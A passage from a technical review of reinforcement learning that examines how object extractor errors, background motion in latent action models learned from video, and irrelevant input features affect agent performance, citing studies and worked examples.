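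Transporter failed more clearly on Battlezone, without any added strips. Agents using its keypoints did no better than random play, while agents using PermaKey's averaged 10,267. The game's view shifts constantly, which makes DISCO's fixed background unsuitable and also makes motion a poor guide to objects.

PermaKey is biased toward anything unpredictable. In Frostbite, it placed keypoints on the scoreboard as well as on the player and the birds. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that it could select unpredictable objects irrelevant to the task, because it does not use reward to choose keypoints.

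### Measuring extraction errors directly

A game score reflects both the extractor and the agent that learns from it. To judge the extractor alone, researchers need a list of the objects that are really there. The OCAtari library can supply one from the game's memory. The paper on the library, *OCAtari* (2023), reports precision and recall for each class of object. Precision, $P$, is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall, $R$, is the share of real objects that the extractor reports. The F-score combines them:

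$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If a screen has five objects and the extractor reports four of them plus four false ones, precision is 50 percent, recall is 80 percent and the F-score is about 62 percent. False objects lower precision, and missed objects lower recall. When an extractor merges two objects, it loses at least one correct detection, and both if the merged object matches neither.

Researchers also use intersection over union (IoU) to measure how well two outlines agree, dividing the area where they overlap by the total area they cover. The same position error lowers IoU more for a small object than for a large one. If a ball is two pixels wide and the extractor places it two pixels too far to the left, the IoU is zero, although the agent may still be able to hit the ball.

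These measures don't reflect how much an object matters to the player. By design, OCAtari's memory reader omits particle effects that don't affect the game, which is sensible for an agent but lowers the reader's F-score and IoU. Delfosse and colleagues instead excluded display elements, such as scores and lives, from the evaluation when they tested SPACE, the detector they improved with motion and object continuity. Their average F-score of 85 percent therefore does not show whether the detector would make DISCO's mistake with a life icon.

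An agent also needs to identify the objects it finds. Delfosse and colleagues addressed this with a continuity loss, a training signal that compares detected objects in successive frames. If the closest object in the next frame also has the most similar description, training makes the two descriptions more alike. It makes the descriptions of other pairs less alike. With both the motion and continuity losses, a simple classifier given one labeled example of each class identified 65 percent of objects correctly, 3.5 times as many as with the original SPACE.

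### Agents that have never met the errors

Delfosse and colleagues also ran their Pong test on Boxing. Agents trained only on exact positions averaged 36 points when given exact positions, −3.5 when given positions from the original SPACE, and 8.4 when given positions from the improved version. The test is demanding because the agents had no chance to learn what kinds of error to expect.

Grandien and colleagues used the same improved detector but trained their agents on its output from the start. They also added a program that tracks objects between frames. On Pong, their best agents averaged 16.8 points with detected objects and 19.0 with exact ones. In the earlier study, switching from exact to detected positions had lowered the Pong agent's score by 31 points. The two studies used different agents and object features, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of training on the detector's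 errors, but the results suggest that an agent can learn to work around many of those errors.

Detected objects worked less well on Boxing, where the agents scored up to 65.0 with them and 97.0 with exact objects. An agent that learned from pixels scored 90.3. Yet the extractor had a higher F-score on Boxing than on Pong, where it often missed the ball. An F-score alone is therefore not enough to predict how much an extractor's errors will lower an agent's score.

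Grandien and colleagues also limited the extractor to areas where the relevant moving objects appear. This kept out the scores and the timer, so in this respect their agents had an easier task than DISCO's. Even so, the extractor classified many trees in Skiing as the player. Grandien and colleagues did not train agents on that game, but they expected the error to confuse any agent that learned from this input.

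Agents seem to cope fairly well with small, scattered errors. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) simulated an imperfect extractor by giving each object a 5 percent chance of going undetected and shifting positions randomly, typically by a few pixels. Agents trained this way learned policies comparable to those of agents given exact input on every game tested except Kangaroo. *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that splitting objects did not significantly hurt agents whose policies are short formulas over the detected objects.

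Longer gaps can be far more damaging. *Prompt Re-Specification and Target-Mask Availability in Mask-Conditioned Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested an agent that uses masks to land on a moving platform. The agent had trained on perfect masks and succeeded in 82.5 percent of attempts when it kept receiving them. Its success rate fell to 1.5 percent with masks from SAM 3, a general-purpose segmentation model that the researchers had fine-tuned.

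SAM 3's masks were accurate when it produced them, but it tended to miss the visible target for several frames in a row, with a median of five. Repairing the masks raised success to 87.0 percent. Correcting different types of error one at a time showed that missing masks mattered much more than inexact outlines. An agent trained on masks with such gaps might have done better.

In Ferraro and colleagues' robot-arm system, an object's features can briefly become wrong as the arm approaches. They suggest, but have not yet tested, giving the policy a running average of each object's features alongside the current ones. The average would smooth out short disturbances, and the current values would still show fast changes.

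Systems that play without further training cannot use reward to adapt to an extractor's errors. In *See, Symbolize, Act*, Baghel and Chopra (2026) asked three general-purpose vision-language models from 2024 and 2025 to list the objects on an Atari screen and then choose an action from the image and the list. On Space Invaders, which can have 20 to 50 objects on screen, the results depended on the quality of the lists.

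| Model | Average F-score of its lists | Image only | Image and own list | Image and exact list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.72 | 80 | 150 | 175 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.19 | 95 | 80 | 170 |
| GPT-4o | 0.12 | 130 | 65 | 185 |

*Space Invaders scores over 600 frames, averaged over two runs. The F-scores cover three games and come from a separate set of deliberately difficult frames.*

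Exact lists of objects helped all three models, but GPT-4o's score halved when it used its own list, even though it still had the image. Low resolution accounts for some of the errors. Claude's F-score on Space Invaders was 0.35 with the original 160 by 210 pixel image and 0.75 with an enlarged one. Enlarging an image adds no information, so Claude had evidently missed or misplaced objects that were present in the smaller version.

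### When poor segmentation still supports good control

Researchers often choose an extractor by how cleanly it separates objects, assuming this will help an agent. Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption more directly in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained several extractors on unlabeled images, then used reinforcement learning to train agents on the resulting features, with three runs per method. The extractors represent an image as a set of slots, lists of numbers that should each describe one object.

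The benefits of pre-trained slots depended on the task. When the agent only had to reach a blue square without touching other objects, most methods succeeded more than 80 percent of the time, including networks that learned directly from pixels. Pre-trained slots had a clear advantage when the agent had to find the odd one out, which requires comparing objects. When it had to push an object to a goal, SLATE was the only pre-trained slot extractor that worked well, and its success rate of about 80 percent was roughly the same as that of an ordinary network trained from pixels. The other slot extractors failed even though the scenes were simple enough to segment well.

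The agent's success also depended on how it combined the slots. With the same SLATE extractor, the agent found the odd object 98 percent of the time when it used a transformer, which has a mechanism for comparing slots with one another, and 24 percent of the time when it used a simpler network that lacks one.

Yoon and colleagues then used a more realistic scene in which a robot finger had to touch one object before any other. SLATE sometimes split objects between slots and did not capture the finger accurately. Its agent still learned faster and succeeded more often than the alternatives, including an agent that received the true state. The slots may have contained the necessary information even though their outlines looked wrong. *CDE* (2025) similarly found that all the methods tested did well on a robot task involving a cabinet, despite inaccurate masks. The researchers suggest that this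 task requires less interaction with the target object than others do.

Segmentation quality can still matter a great deal. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) saved one extractor at several stages of training and built a world model from each version, keeping the rest of the system the same. The task, PushT, was to push a T-shaped block into a target position. Success rates correlated with two measures of segmentation quality, at 0.96 and 0.94, until both leveled off. These correlations may overstate the importance of clean outlines, since an extractor's features can improve in other ways as it trains.

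A second comparison suggests that other information can make up for poor slots. Agents using an extractor that broke objects apart and mixed them with the background succeeded 74.7 percent of the time on PushT, compared with 84.7 percent for those using a better extractor. Success with the weaker extractor rose to 85.3 percent when the world model also received measurements of the agent's own state and learned to predict hidden slots from the others.

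On another task, in which a robot arm moved a cube, segmentation scores were high from the start and were a poor predictor of success. Nazirjonov and colleagues attribute this to the arm, which is large and easy to segment and so dominates the score. The cube is small and contributes little, so an extractor could score well even if it poorly described the one object the robot has to move.

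## Motion codes learned from video that record the background

Video is plentiful, but it seldom comes with a record of which button a player pressed or how a robot drove its motors. A latent action model compresses the whole change between two video frames into a short code called the latent action. Researchers hope this code will stand for the action the agent took, but when the background moves as well as the agent, the code often records the background.

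### Inferring actions from pairs of frames

Many of these models build on LAPO (Latent Action Policies), which Schmidt and Jiang introduced in 2023. It trains two networks together. The inverse model receives two successive frames, $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$, and produces a code $z_t$. The forward model receives only the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame:

$$z_t = f_{\text{inv}}(o_t, o_{t+1}), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+1} = f_{\text{fwd}}(o_t, z_t)$$

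Both networks learn by reducing the prediction error

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \hat{o}_{t+1} - o_{t+1} \rVert^2\right]$$

The code $z_t$ has to carry any information about the second frame that the forward model can't predict from the first. The code is much smaller than a frame, so the inverse model can't copy the whole second frame into it. When a robot arm moves against a still background, the shortest useful description of the change is the arm's motion, which is close to the action.

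Training an agent takes three stages:

1. The two networks learn from unlabeled video.
2. The inverse model assigns a code to every pair of frames. A policy then learns to predict that code from the current frame alone. This is behavior cloning, which means training a policy to copy recorded behavior.
3. A small decoder learns to convert codes into real actions, using a few recordings that include the actions.

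No stage uses reward, so the agent can only imitate the behavior in the video. If the codes describe the background, the policy in the second stage learns to predict the background, and the decoder gets little information about the agent's actions.

### Why the larger motion wins

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, simplified the problem until they could solve it exactly. They replaced both networks with linear maps and assumed that the next observation is

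$$o' = o + q + \varepsilon$$

where $q$ is the change the action causes and $\varepsilon$ is every other change. The inverse model is $z = Co + Do'$ and the forward model is $\hat{o}' = Ao + Bz$. If neither kind of change correlates with the current observation, the loss reduces to

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert (BD - I)(q + \varepsilon) \rVert^2\right]$$

This is the objective of principal component analysis, a standard method that summarizes data by keeping the directions in which they vary most. The two kinds of change appear only as a sum, so the loss doesn't favor either. The lowest possible loss is the total variance along the directions that don't fit into the code.

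Suppose each frame consists of two numbers, the position of the agent and the position of a cloud behind it. Between frames, the agent's position changes with variance 1 and the cloud's with variance 4. The two changes are independent and have mean zero, and the code can store only one number.

| What the code records | Variance it accounts for | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's change | 1 | 4 |
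| An equal mix of the two | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The cloud's change | 4 | 1 |

*Illustrative: the variances are invented.*

Training therefore produces a code that describes the cloud and contains nothing about the action. If the agent's variance were larger than the cloud's, the same procedure would produce a code for the agent. MOREL's extractor probably favored the beams in Beam Rider for a similar reason.

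The linear model also shows why the method works on clean video. If $\varepsilon$ is zero and the code has at least as many dimensions as the action, the loss can reach zero and the code captures the action's whole effect, even without action labels in training.

Noise is more harmful when it changes many pixels together. A person walking past does this, which concentrates the added variance in a few directions that can then have more variance than the action's. Flicker that affects every pixel independently and equally adds the same variance in every direction, so the action's directions still have the most.

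Zhang and colleagues also found that the code focuses less on the agent when the actions in the video correlate with observations, and they conclude that more random behavior makes better training data. This is probably because the forward model can predict a habitual action's effect from the first frame, without information from the code. That is a problem because the videos most worth imitating show skilled people, whose actions usually depend closely on what is in front of them.

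### The next background leaks into the code

In the example, the background won because it varied more. Lee and colleagues proved a result that does not depend on which change is larger. It uses the exogenous block model, with the background as the exogenous state $e$, and adds these assumptions:

- The rendering of images and the agent's own transitions are deterministic, and the recorded behavior does not depend on the background.
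- An action's effect on the observation may depend on the background but not on the agent's current state.
- The inverse and forward models are linear.
- Changes in the next background state, $e'$, affect the observation in every direction.

Under these assumptions, every code that minimizes the reconstruction loss depends on $e'$. If the best code did not depend on $e'$, the prediction $Ao + Bz$ would be the same for every next background, because the first frame doesn't depend on $e'$ either. Some avoidable error would then remain. The inverse model receives the second frame, so one can keep $A$ and $B$ fixed and choose new values of $C$ and $D$ that copy the missing part of that frame into the code. This lowers the loss, so the original code was not the best one.

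The last assumption is strong. In the cloud example, swapping the variances makes the best code record only the agent. That doesn't contradict the proof, because the cloud never changes the number that describes the agent. Camera shake and changing light do alter the agent's own pixels, so they fit the assumption better than a distant cloud does. The proof shows that some leakage occurs, but not that it is large. In simulations with linear models, Lee and colleagues found that the leakage and the error in recovering the action grew as the background switched more often.

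The researchers then tested for leakage in LAPA, a latent action model for robots, using real recordings of a robot arm. A companion dataset shows the same movements with a different, simulated robot drawn into the scene. They gave the inverse model the original first frame and the altered second frame, then gave the forward model the original first frame and the resulting code. If the code described only the movement, the forward model should have predicted the original second frame.

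The prediction looked like the altered frame instead. Lee and colleagues measured similarity in decibels, where a drop of 10 means ten times the squared error. The swap lowered the prediction's similarity to the original second frame by 7.3 decibels, which means about 5.4 times the squared error. Its similarity to the altered frame was only 1.9 decibels lower than when both frames showed the altered robot, or about 1.5 times the squared error.

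This is good evidence that the code carries the appearance of the next frame. It is weaker evidence about ordinary video, because the swapped pair shows one robot turning into another, and a code trained to describe changes should include that change. The swap also alters the robot, not the scenery behind it.

### A better code but not a much better agent

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, measured the damage from distractors on the Distracting Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks with video backgrounds, a shaking camera and changing colors. The four tasks they used were cheetah-run, walker-run, hopper-hop and humanoid-walk. For each task they recorded 5,000 expert trajectories of 1,000 steps, with images of 64 by 64 pixels and 60 background videos. They chose the hardest setting in which behavior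 cloning trained on every action label could still match the expert. All results are averages over three random seeds.

They judged the codes with a linear probe, a linear predictor trained to recover the true action from the code without changing the code. They judged the agents by running all three stages with between 2 and 128 labeled trajectories, then letting each agent act for 25 episodes. With distractors, LAPO did worse than simpler methods such as cloning behavior from the few labeled trajectories alone.

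The researchers first removed a step that rounds each code to one of a fixed set of values. This helped a lot on clean video but hardly at all with distractors. They then made four more changes and called the result LAOM (Latent Action Observation Model):

- The inverse model learned from frames up to ten steps apart, not just successive ones. This doubled the quality of the codes, as measured by the probe.
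- The code grew from 128 numbers to 8,192, which improved quality by a further factor of 2.5.
- The forward model predicted a compact representation of the next frame instead of its pixels. On its own this made training unstable and the probe's error slightly worse.
- Random shifts, rotations and changes of perspective in the training images restored stability and reduced the error further.

Together these changes improved the codes eightfold, as measured by the probe, making them nearly as good as codes learned from clean video. But the agents' performance at most doubled and remained far below what the same method achieved without distractors.

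A good probe score shows that the code contains the action, but not that a policy can easily learn to produce the code. In the cloud example, a code with room for two numbers can record both the agent and the cloud. A probe then recovers the action perfectly, but the policy has to predict the entire code, and four fifths of the code's variance comes from the cloud. Nikulin and colleagues suspect the same problem in LAOM. A very large code includes the action along with nearly everything else that changed, so the policy wastes capacity on the background and may learn false connections between the background and the action.

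Researchers usually limit the code's size to force out irrelevant detail, but this is not enough by itself. The linear analysis shows that a tight limit keeps whatever varies most. When Nikulin and colleagues cut LAOM's code from 8,192 numbers to 64, its performance fell by 63 percent.

### Why video alone may not be enough

A theoretical result suggests that LAPO's design is not the only cause of the difficulty. Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) compared learning from video with learning from trajectories that include the actions in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*. They studied codes for single observations, which a reinforcement learning algorithm later uses unchanged.

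Two common ways of learning from video are predicting future frames and temporal contrastive learning, which trains a model to predict whether two frames come from the same sequence. Both provably give codes that support efficient reinforcement learning when the only noise is independent from one frame to the next. But if the background has its own predictable motion, learning from video can require exponentially more data than learning from trajectories with action labels. In that case, no compact code learned from video alone can guarantee efficient reinforcement learning later.

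A simple example, different from the one in their proof, shows where an exponential could come from. Suppose a video shows 20 identical figures, each of which jumps left or right at random at every step. The agent controls one of them, but nothing in the video shows which one. A code that records every figure's jump needs $2^{20}$ values, about a million, while a code that records only one figure's jump has a 1 in 20 chance of following the right figure. Action labels quickly identify the agent's figure, because after 20 labeled steps the chance that any of the other 19 has matched every action is about 1 in 55,000.

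Misra and colleagues also ran experiments on a grid-navigation task and two tasks from the first-person shooter ViZDoom. Predicting future frames and temporal contrastive learning both worked when the background had no motion of its own. When the background moved on its own, contrastive learning was especially likely to fail, because it could meet its objective using the background alone. Predicting future frames worked somewhat better, but its performance fell quickly as background motion increased. A method that learned from action labels continued to work well.

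The theorem describes the worst case, so it does not rule out success on videos where the agent is the largest moving thing, or where a researcher has other information about which motion matters. It covers only codes for observations, but the weak results of LAPO and LAOM suggest that latent actions have the same ambiguity.

### A few labels during training

Even LAOM needs some action labels for its final stage. Nikulin and colleagues found that using the same labels earlier, while the model was still learning the code, helped far more. They added a linear layer to predict the true action from the code whenever a label was available. With 128 labeled trajectories, about 2.5 percent of the data, this raised performance 4.2-fold on average. The agents scored 0.44 on a scale where 1 is the performance of behavior cloning with every label.

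The labels also made smaller codes practical. Shrinking the code from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 16 percent with labels, compared with 63 percent without them. The method also compared well with a more direct use of labels, in which an inverse model learns real actions from the labeled trajectories and then labels the rest of the video. The inverse model predicted actions less accurately when the background videos were new.

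Lee and colleagues offer an explanation that covers more than action labels. Suppose the code has to predict some target $y$ whose squared change is at most $\eta$ when only the background differs. Let $z$ and $\tilde{z}$ be the codes for the same movement against two backgrounds, let $W$ be the linear map from codes to targets, and let $L_y$ be the average squared error of the predictions. They proved for the linear case that

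$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert W(z - \tilde{z}) \rVert^2\right] \le 6L_y + 3\eta$$

If the predictions are accurate and the target hardly depends on the background, the two codes must be nearly the same in every respect that affects $W$'s output. An action label is an ideal target because it doesn't depend on the background at all.

The bound constrains the whole code only if the target has at least as many dimensions as the code. Actions in cheetah-run have six dimensions, so labels leave most of an 8,192-number code unconstrained. Consistent with this, Nikulin and colleagues found that a separate network trained to rebuild images from LAOM's internal features could reproduce the background videos, even when LAOM had been trained with labels.

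On the recordings of a real robot arm, Lee and colleagues found that training with labels reduced the error in recovering the arm's movement from 0.42 to 0.12. Always guessing the average would give an error of roughly 1. After this training, predictions in the frame-swap test were also closer to the original frame than to the altered one.

But latent actions are attractive because they can be learned from videos without action labels, and it isn't clear that labels from elsewhere can fill the gap. Nikulin and colleagues trained on three of their tasks and took labels only from the fourth. The labels made the codes more useful, but the final agents did no better than agents that cloned the labeled trajectories from scratch. They suggest that tracking a person's hands in first-person video might substitute for action labels. They also used the true actions to choose the training settings for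 all their models, so their scores are closer to an upper bound than to what someone without labels could expect.

### Scoring only the agent's pixels

Optical flow is another possible target, and it needs no action labels. Lee and colleagues tested it on cheetah-run. LAPO's agents achieved 5 percent of the reference return, compared with 18 percent after adding flow prediction and 15 percent after adding action labels. The test used changing colors and camera positions as distractors, but no video backgrounds. When the background moves, the flow includes its motion, so the target depends on the background.

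LAOF, a method by Bu and colleagues, tries to avoid this problem by predicting flow only inside a mask that covers the agent. In *Segment to Focus*, Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026) found that LAOF barely improved on LAPO in the Distracting Control Suite. The images are small, and flow from the moving background spilled into the mask, so much of the motion the code had to describe was the background's. They acknowledge that LAOF did well in its original tests and that a better flow program might fix the problem.

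Their own method, MaskLAM, applies the mask directly to LAPO's loss:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \frac{1}{\lVert M_{t+1} \rVert_1} \left\lVert M_{t+1} \odot (\hat{o}_{t+1} - o_{t+1}) \right\rVert^2$$

The mask $M_{t+1}$ is 1 on the agent's pixels in the second frame and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies the two images pixel by pixel. Dividing by the number of agent pixels keeps the loss on the same scale when the agent looks larger or smaller. In the cloud example, the mask removes the cloud's variance of 4 from the loss, so a one-number code would record the agent.

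Someone draws a box around the agent in the first frame, and SAM 2.1, an earlier version of the segmentation model SAM 3, produces the masks. Both networks receive the mask along with the whole image. Fechner and colleagues preferred this to erasing the background because things outside the mask can help explain how the agent moves, such as the ground a running body pushes against. In their tests, erasing the background worked equally well, perhaps because the surroundings had little effect on how these agents moved.

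They compared the methods on the four control tasks and on ten Meta-World robot-arm tasks with video backgrounds. All results use three seeds and background videos that did not appear in training.

| Method | Control tasks, clean | Control tasks, distractors | Robot arm, clean | Robot arm, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| LAOF | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
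| Object slots | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| MaskLAM, SAM masks | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| MaskLAM, exact masks | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| LAOM with action labels | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

*Average return for the control tasks and success rate for the robot arm, where 1 matches the expert. From Fechner and colleagues, rounded.*

On the control tasks, distractors cut LAPO's return from 0.24 to 0.08. MaskLAM raised it to 0.38 with exact masks and did almost as well with SAM's masks. The masks don't need to be very precise. When Fechner and colleagues grew or shrank them by up to three pixels on the robot-arm tasks, MaskLAM's codes still described the action better than those of the other methods without labels.

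MaskLAM also doubled LAPO's return on clean video, so not all of the gain comes from removing distractors. Fechner and colleagues suggest that LAPO's code uses some of its capacity for the background even when nothing there moves. The masked loss was the most important part of MaskLAM, and removing it more than doubled the error in recovering the action. MaskLAM's inverse model also learns from frames up to ten steps apart, as LAOM's does, but this contributed less.

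MaskLAM still loses about a quarter of its return when distractors are present. The camera and color changes affect the agent's own pixels, so a mask cannot remove them. MaskLAM also performs worse than LAOM with labels on the control tasks, although a probe recovers the action slightly more accurately from MaskLAM's codes. Fechner and colleagues suspect that codes trained with labels work better when the agent enters situations the expert never encountered. Humanoid-walk provides little evidence about any of the methods, since LAOM with labels reached only 4 percent of the expert's return there and MaskLAM with exact masks 8 percent.

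The method requires someone to specify what the agent is, and it assumes that an action's effects are visible on the agent itself. This assumption suits a running cheetah but would be harder to meet in a shooting game. In Beam Rider, moving sideways changes the ship's pixels, but firing produces a torpedo that soon leaves the ship. With a mask around the ship, training would do little to make the code record the shot.

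### Do object slots help?

*Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (Klepach, Nikulin and colleagues, 2025) uses VideoSAUR, a network that learns from unlabeled video to divide a scene into slots. To pick out the agent without a person pointing to it, the researchers use a linear probe to test how well each slot predicts the action on a small labeled set, and keep the best one. They then train LAPO to predict how that slot changes, so motion recorded in the other slots no longer affects the loss. In a variant, they use the slot's mask to keep only the object in each image and train LAPO on the masked images.

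With moving backgrounds alone, both versions raised the average return on the four control tasks from 0.13 to 0.24, halfway to the 0.35 that LAPO achieved on clean video. With camera and color changes as well, slots raised it from 0.08 to 0.22 and cut-outs raised it to 0.15. VideoSAUR relies on features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network. Giving LAPO those features without the slots did not help on one robot-arm task, which suggests that the features alone do not explain the gain.

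Fechner and colleagues also found that slots helped on the robot-arm tasks, where success with distractors rose from 0.64 to 0.83. But on the control tasks, their slot-based agents scored 0.05, below LAPO's 0.08. Both groups tested moving backgrounds, camera shake and color changes together, and LAPO scored 0.08 in both studies, so the type of distractor does not explain the disagreement. The two groups' slot-based systems did differ in several ways.

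| | Klepach and colleagues | Fechner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Slot network's training | 100,000 steps | 25,000 steps |
| Number of slots | 4, or 8 for humanoid-walk | 4 |
| Size of the latent action | 8,192 numbers | 128 numbers |
| Latent action training | 30 passes over 5 million transitions | 1 pass over 9 million transitions |
| Choice of settings | Tuned for each model | Published settings, adjusted so that training converged |

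*Settings for the slot-based agents on the control tasks.*

Fechner and colleagues trace the failure to the slots. In one run on cheetah-run, the same slot contained the cheetah in every image they sampled, but in another run the cheetah switched between the third and fourth slots. The latent action model uses one slot throughout, so it received an input without the agent whenever the cheetah was in the other slot.

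Klepach and colleagues had anticipated this problem. Each slot in their method learns its own starting values, which stay fixed after training so that the slot should continue to pick out the same kind of object. It isn't clear whether Fechner and colleagues used fixed starting values, and their shorter training may also have made the slots less stable.

The size of the code could also matter. Fechner and colleagues gave every method a code of 128 numbers to keep the comparison fair, which may have hurt a method designed for 8,192. The difference in latent action training is harder to judge, because Klepach and colleagues made more passes over the data but updated the model less often in each pass.

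The scores on clean video also suggest a problem with the slot system. Fechner and colleagues' slot-based agents scored 0.13 and LAPO scored 0.24, so the slots were losing useful information even without distractors. Their result is therefore better evidence that slots are fragile than that slots cannot filter out a moving background. Testing both groups' settings on the same data, changing one at a time, would show which difference matters.

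## Why useless inputs slow learning when the useful ones are present

Suppose an extractor reports every enemy correctly, but also the light beams, the flicker of the scoreboard and the clouds. Nothing in the input marks these extra features as useless, so the learner has to find that out from experience before it can ignore them. Until then, they distort its estimates.

### Counting states and weights

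Irrelevant inputs slow learning most when the agent keeps a table with a separate entry for every state. Suppose a task has 100 relevant states, and we add ten irrelevant yes-or-no variables, such as whether each of ten background lights is on. The table now needs $100 \times 2^{10} = 102{,}400$ states. If the agent has five actions and must try each one ten times in every state, 5,000 tries become more than five million. The agent can't apply what it learns under one pattern of lights to the same situation under another. The size of the slowdown depends on which patterns occur. If all ten lights always switched together, there would be only 200 states.

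Agents that compute values from features avoid most of this repetition, because a feature's weight applies in every state. They still pay for useless features, as a linear model shows. Suppose the model predicts a noisy target from $d$ features, and ordinary least squares chooses the weights that give the smallest squared error on $n$ samples. When $n$ is much larger than $d$, the error on new data exceeds the unavoidable noise by about

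$$\text{excess error} \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The reason is easiest to see when the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Each estimated weight is then off by a random amount with variance of about $\sigma^2/n$, and these errors add up over the $d$ weights. A useless feature costs as much as a useful one. Its correct weight is zero, but the estimate usually lands a little above or below zero.

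With a noise variance of 1 and 1,000 samples, a learner with ten features has an excess error of 0.01. Adding 200 useless features raises it to 0.21. The learner would need 21,000 samples to bring it back to 0.01.

The formula underestimates the error as the number of features approaches the number of samples. Once there are more features than samples, least squares has infinitely many solutions that fit the data perfectly. The formula also assumes independent samples and a fixed target, which reinforcement learning usually lacks.

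### Moving targets and changing policies

Many agents learn the value of a state before the game ends by using a bootstrapped target, $r + \gamma \hat{V}(s')$. This adds the reward just received to the agent's own estimate for the next state, multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$. If a stray weight on the beams distorts the estimate for the next state, it also distorts the target for the current one. When each round of updates adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, the final estimate can in the worst case be off by $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 times $\epsilon$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Random errors add up to less because they partly cancel.

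The policy also changes during training. A state's value depends on how the agent plays afterward, so old samples may come from a policy the agent no longer follows.

A policy that responds to a useless input also distorts the new data it collects. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem entanglement. Suppose a stray weight makes the agent steer left whenever the beams brighten. The ship still has no effect on the beams, but its position is now correlated with their brightness in the data, which makes it harder to tell which of them matters.

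The same paper explains why an agent can't always test which inputs matter before it explores. An action may affect a variable only in a situation that takes planning to reach, such as standing at a switch behind a locked door. The agent has to explore to discover that the variable matters, but it would explore more efficiently if it already knew.

### When dropping a variable is unsafe

In *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, Jong and Stone (2005) tried to find variables that an agent can leave out. They call a variable "policy irrelevant" in a given situation if the same action is optimal there whatever value the variable takes. Dropping such a variable can still lead to the wrong policy, as they show with a small example.

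The agent makes two choices. At the start, action A gives a reward of 0 and leads to a good state, while action B gives a reward of 1 and leads to a poor state. Only the variable $Y$ distinguishes the two states. In the good state, both actions give a reward of 3. In the poor state, A gives 0 and B gives 1. Choosing A and then B gives the highest total reward, 3, and an agent can follow that plan without observing $Y$.

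An agent that *learns* without $Y$ treats the good state and the poor state as the same state. Both first moves then appear to lead there, and B gives 1 more reward, so the agent chooses B and ends up with 2. The agent needed $Y$ to discover the best policy, though not to carry it out. $Y$ also affects future reward, so it is not a distractor, and a bisimulation would keep it.

If an agent receives two copies of an important variable, each is irrelevant given the other, but dropping both would remove information the agent needs.

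Jong and Stone's solution is to drop variables only inside an option, a temporary routine that the agent can choose as if it were a single action. The agent still receives every variable when it decides whether to start the routine, so it can learn to avoid the routine where the dropped variables matter.

One experiment used a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger on a 5-by-5 grid and drives them to one of four landmarks. The passenger's destination does not matter until the passenger is in the taxi. A statistical test detected this irrelevance by comparing value estimates from 25 separate training runs. Each run lasted about 75,000 steps, so the test needed nearly 1.9 million steps of training on a task with only 500 states.

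The benefit came later, on 10-by-10 grids with new walls, where agents with the discovered routines reached a good policy much faster than agents without them. This approach therefore makes sense only when an agent will face several similar tasks.

### Setting weights to exactly zero

A cheaper approach is to discourage the learner from using many features at all. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Regularization and Feature Selection in Least-Squares Temporal Difference Learning*, added an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, to a linear value learner. The learner looks for weights $w$ that solve

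$$w = \arg\min_u \; \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \Phi u - (R + \gamma \Phi' w)\right\rVert^2 + \beta \lVert u \rVert_1$$

Each row of $\Phi$ holds the features of a visited state, the same row of $\Phi'$ holds those of the next state, and $R$ holds the rewards. The part in parentheses is the bootstrapped target. Because $w$ appears on both sides, the problem is not an ordinary minimization, and Kolter and Ng had to devise a special algorithm to solve it.

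Under this penalty, a feature's weight stays at exactly zero unless the feature's correlation with the remaining error reaches the threshold $\beta$. Most useless features never reach it. The more common L2 penalty, which uses squared weights, shrinks the weights but seldom makes any of them zero, so each of a thousand useless features still adds a small error.

Kolter and Ng first compared the penalties on a chain of 20 states with rewards at both ends. The learner received six useful features and up to 4,000 features of random noise. Both penalties worked well without the noise features, but when there were many noise features, the learner earned significantly more reward with L1 from the same data.

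The second test was mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The learner had 1,365 features and at most 500 samples, so the least-squares formula no longer applied. With L1, the car reached the top in all 20 trials, and with L2 it never did. This shows that L1 can choose among too many features, but the features were overlapping descriptions of the car's position and speed at different levels of detail, not distractors, so the chain test is better evidence about irrelevant features.

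### A separate step size for each input

Richard Sutton's IDBD (Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta), published in 1992, leaves every input in place but changes how fast the learner adjusts each weight. Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, with Sutton among them, describe the method and compare it with newer ones. If $\delta$ is the prediction error and $x_i$ is an input, the two updates are

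$$\log \alpha_i \leftarrow \log \alpha_i + \theta\, \delta\, x_i\, h_i, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\, \delta\, x_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the step size for input $i$, $h_i$ is a fading record of recent changes to its weight, and $\theta$ controls how fast the step sizes themselves change. A step size grows when recent errors keep pushing the weight in the same direction and shrinks when they push it back and forth. Errors push the weight of a useless input up and down at random, so the weight gradually stops moving.

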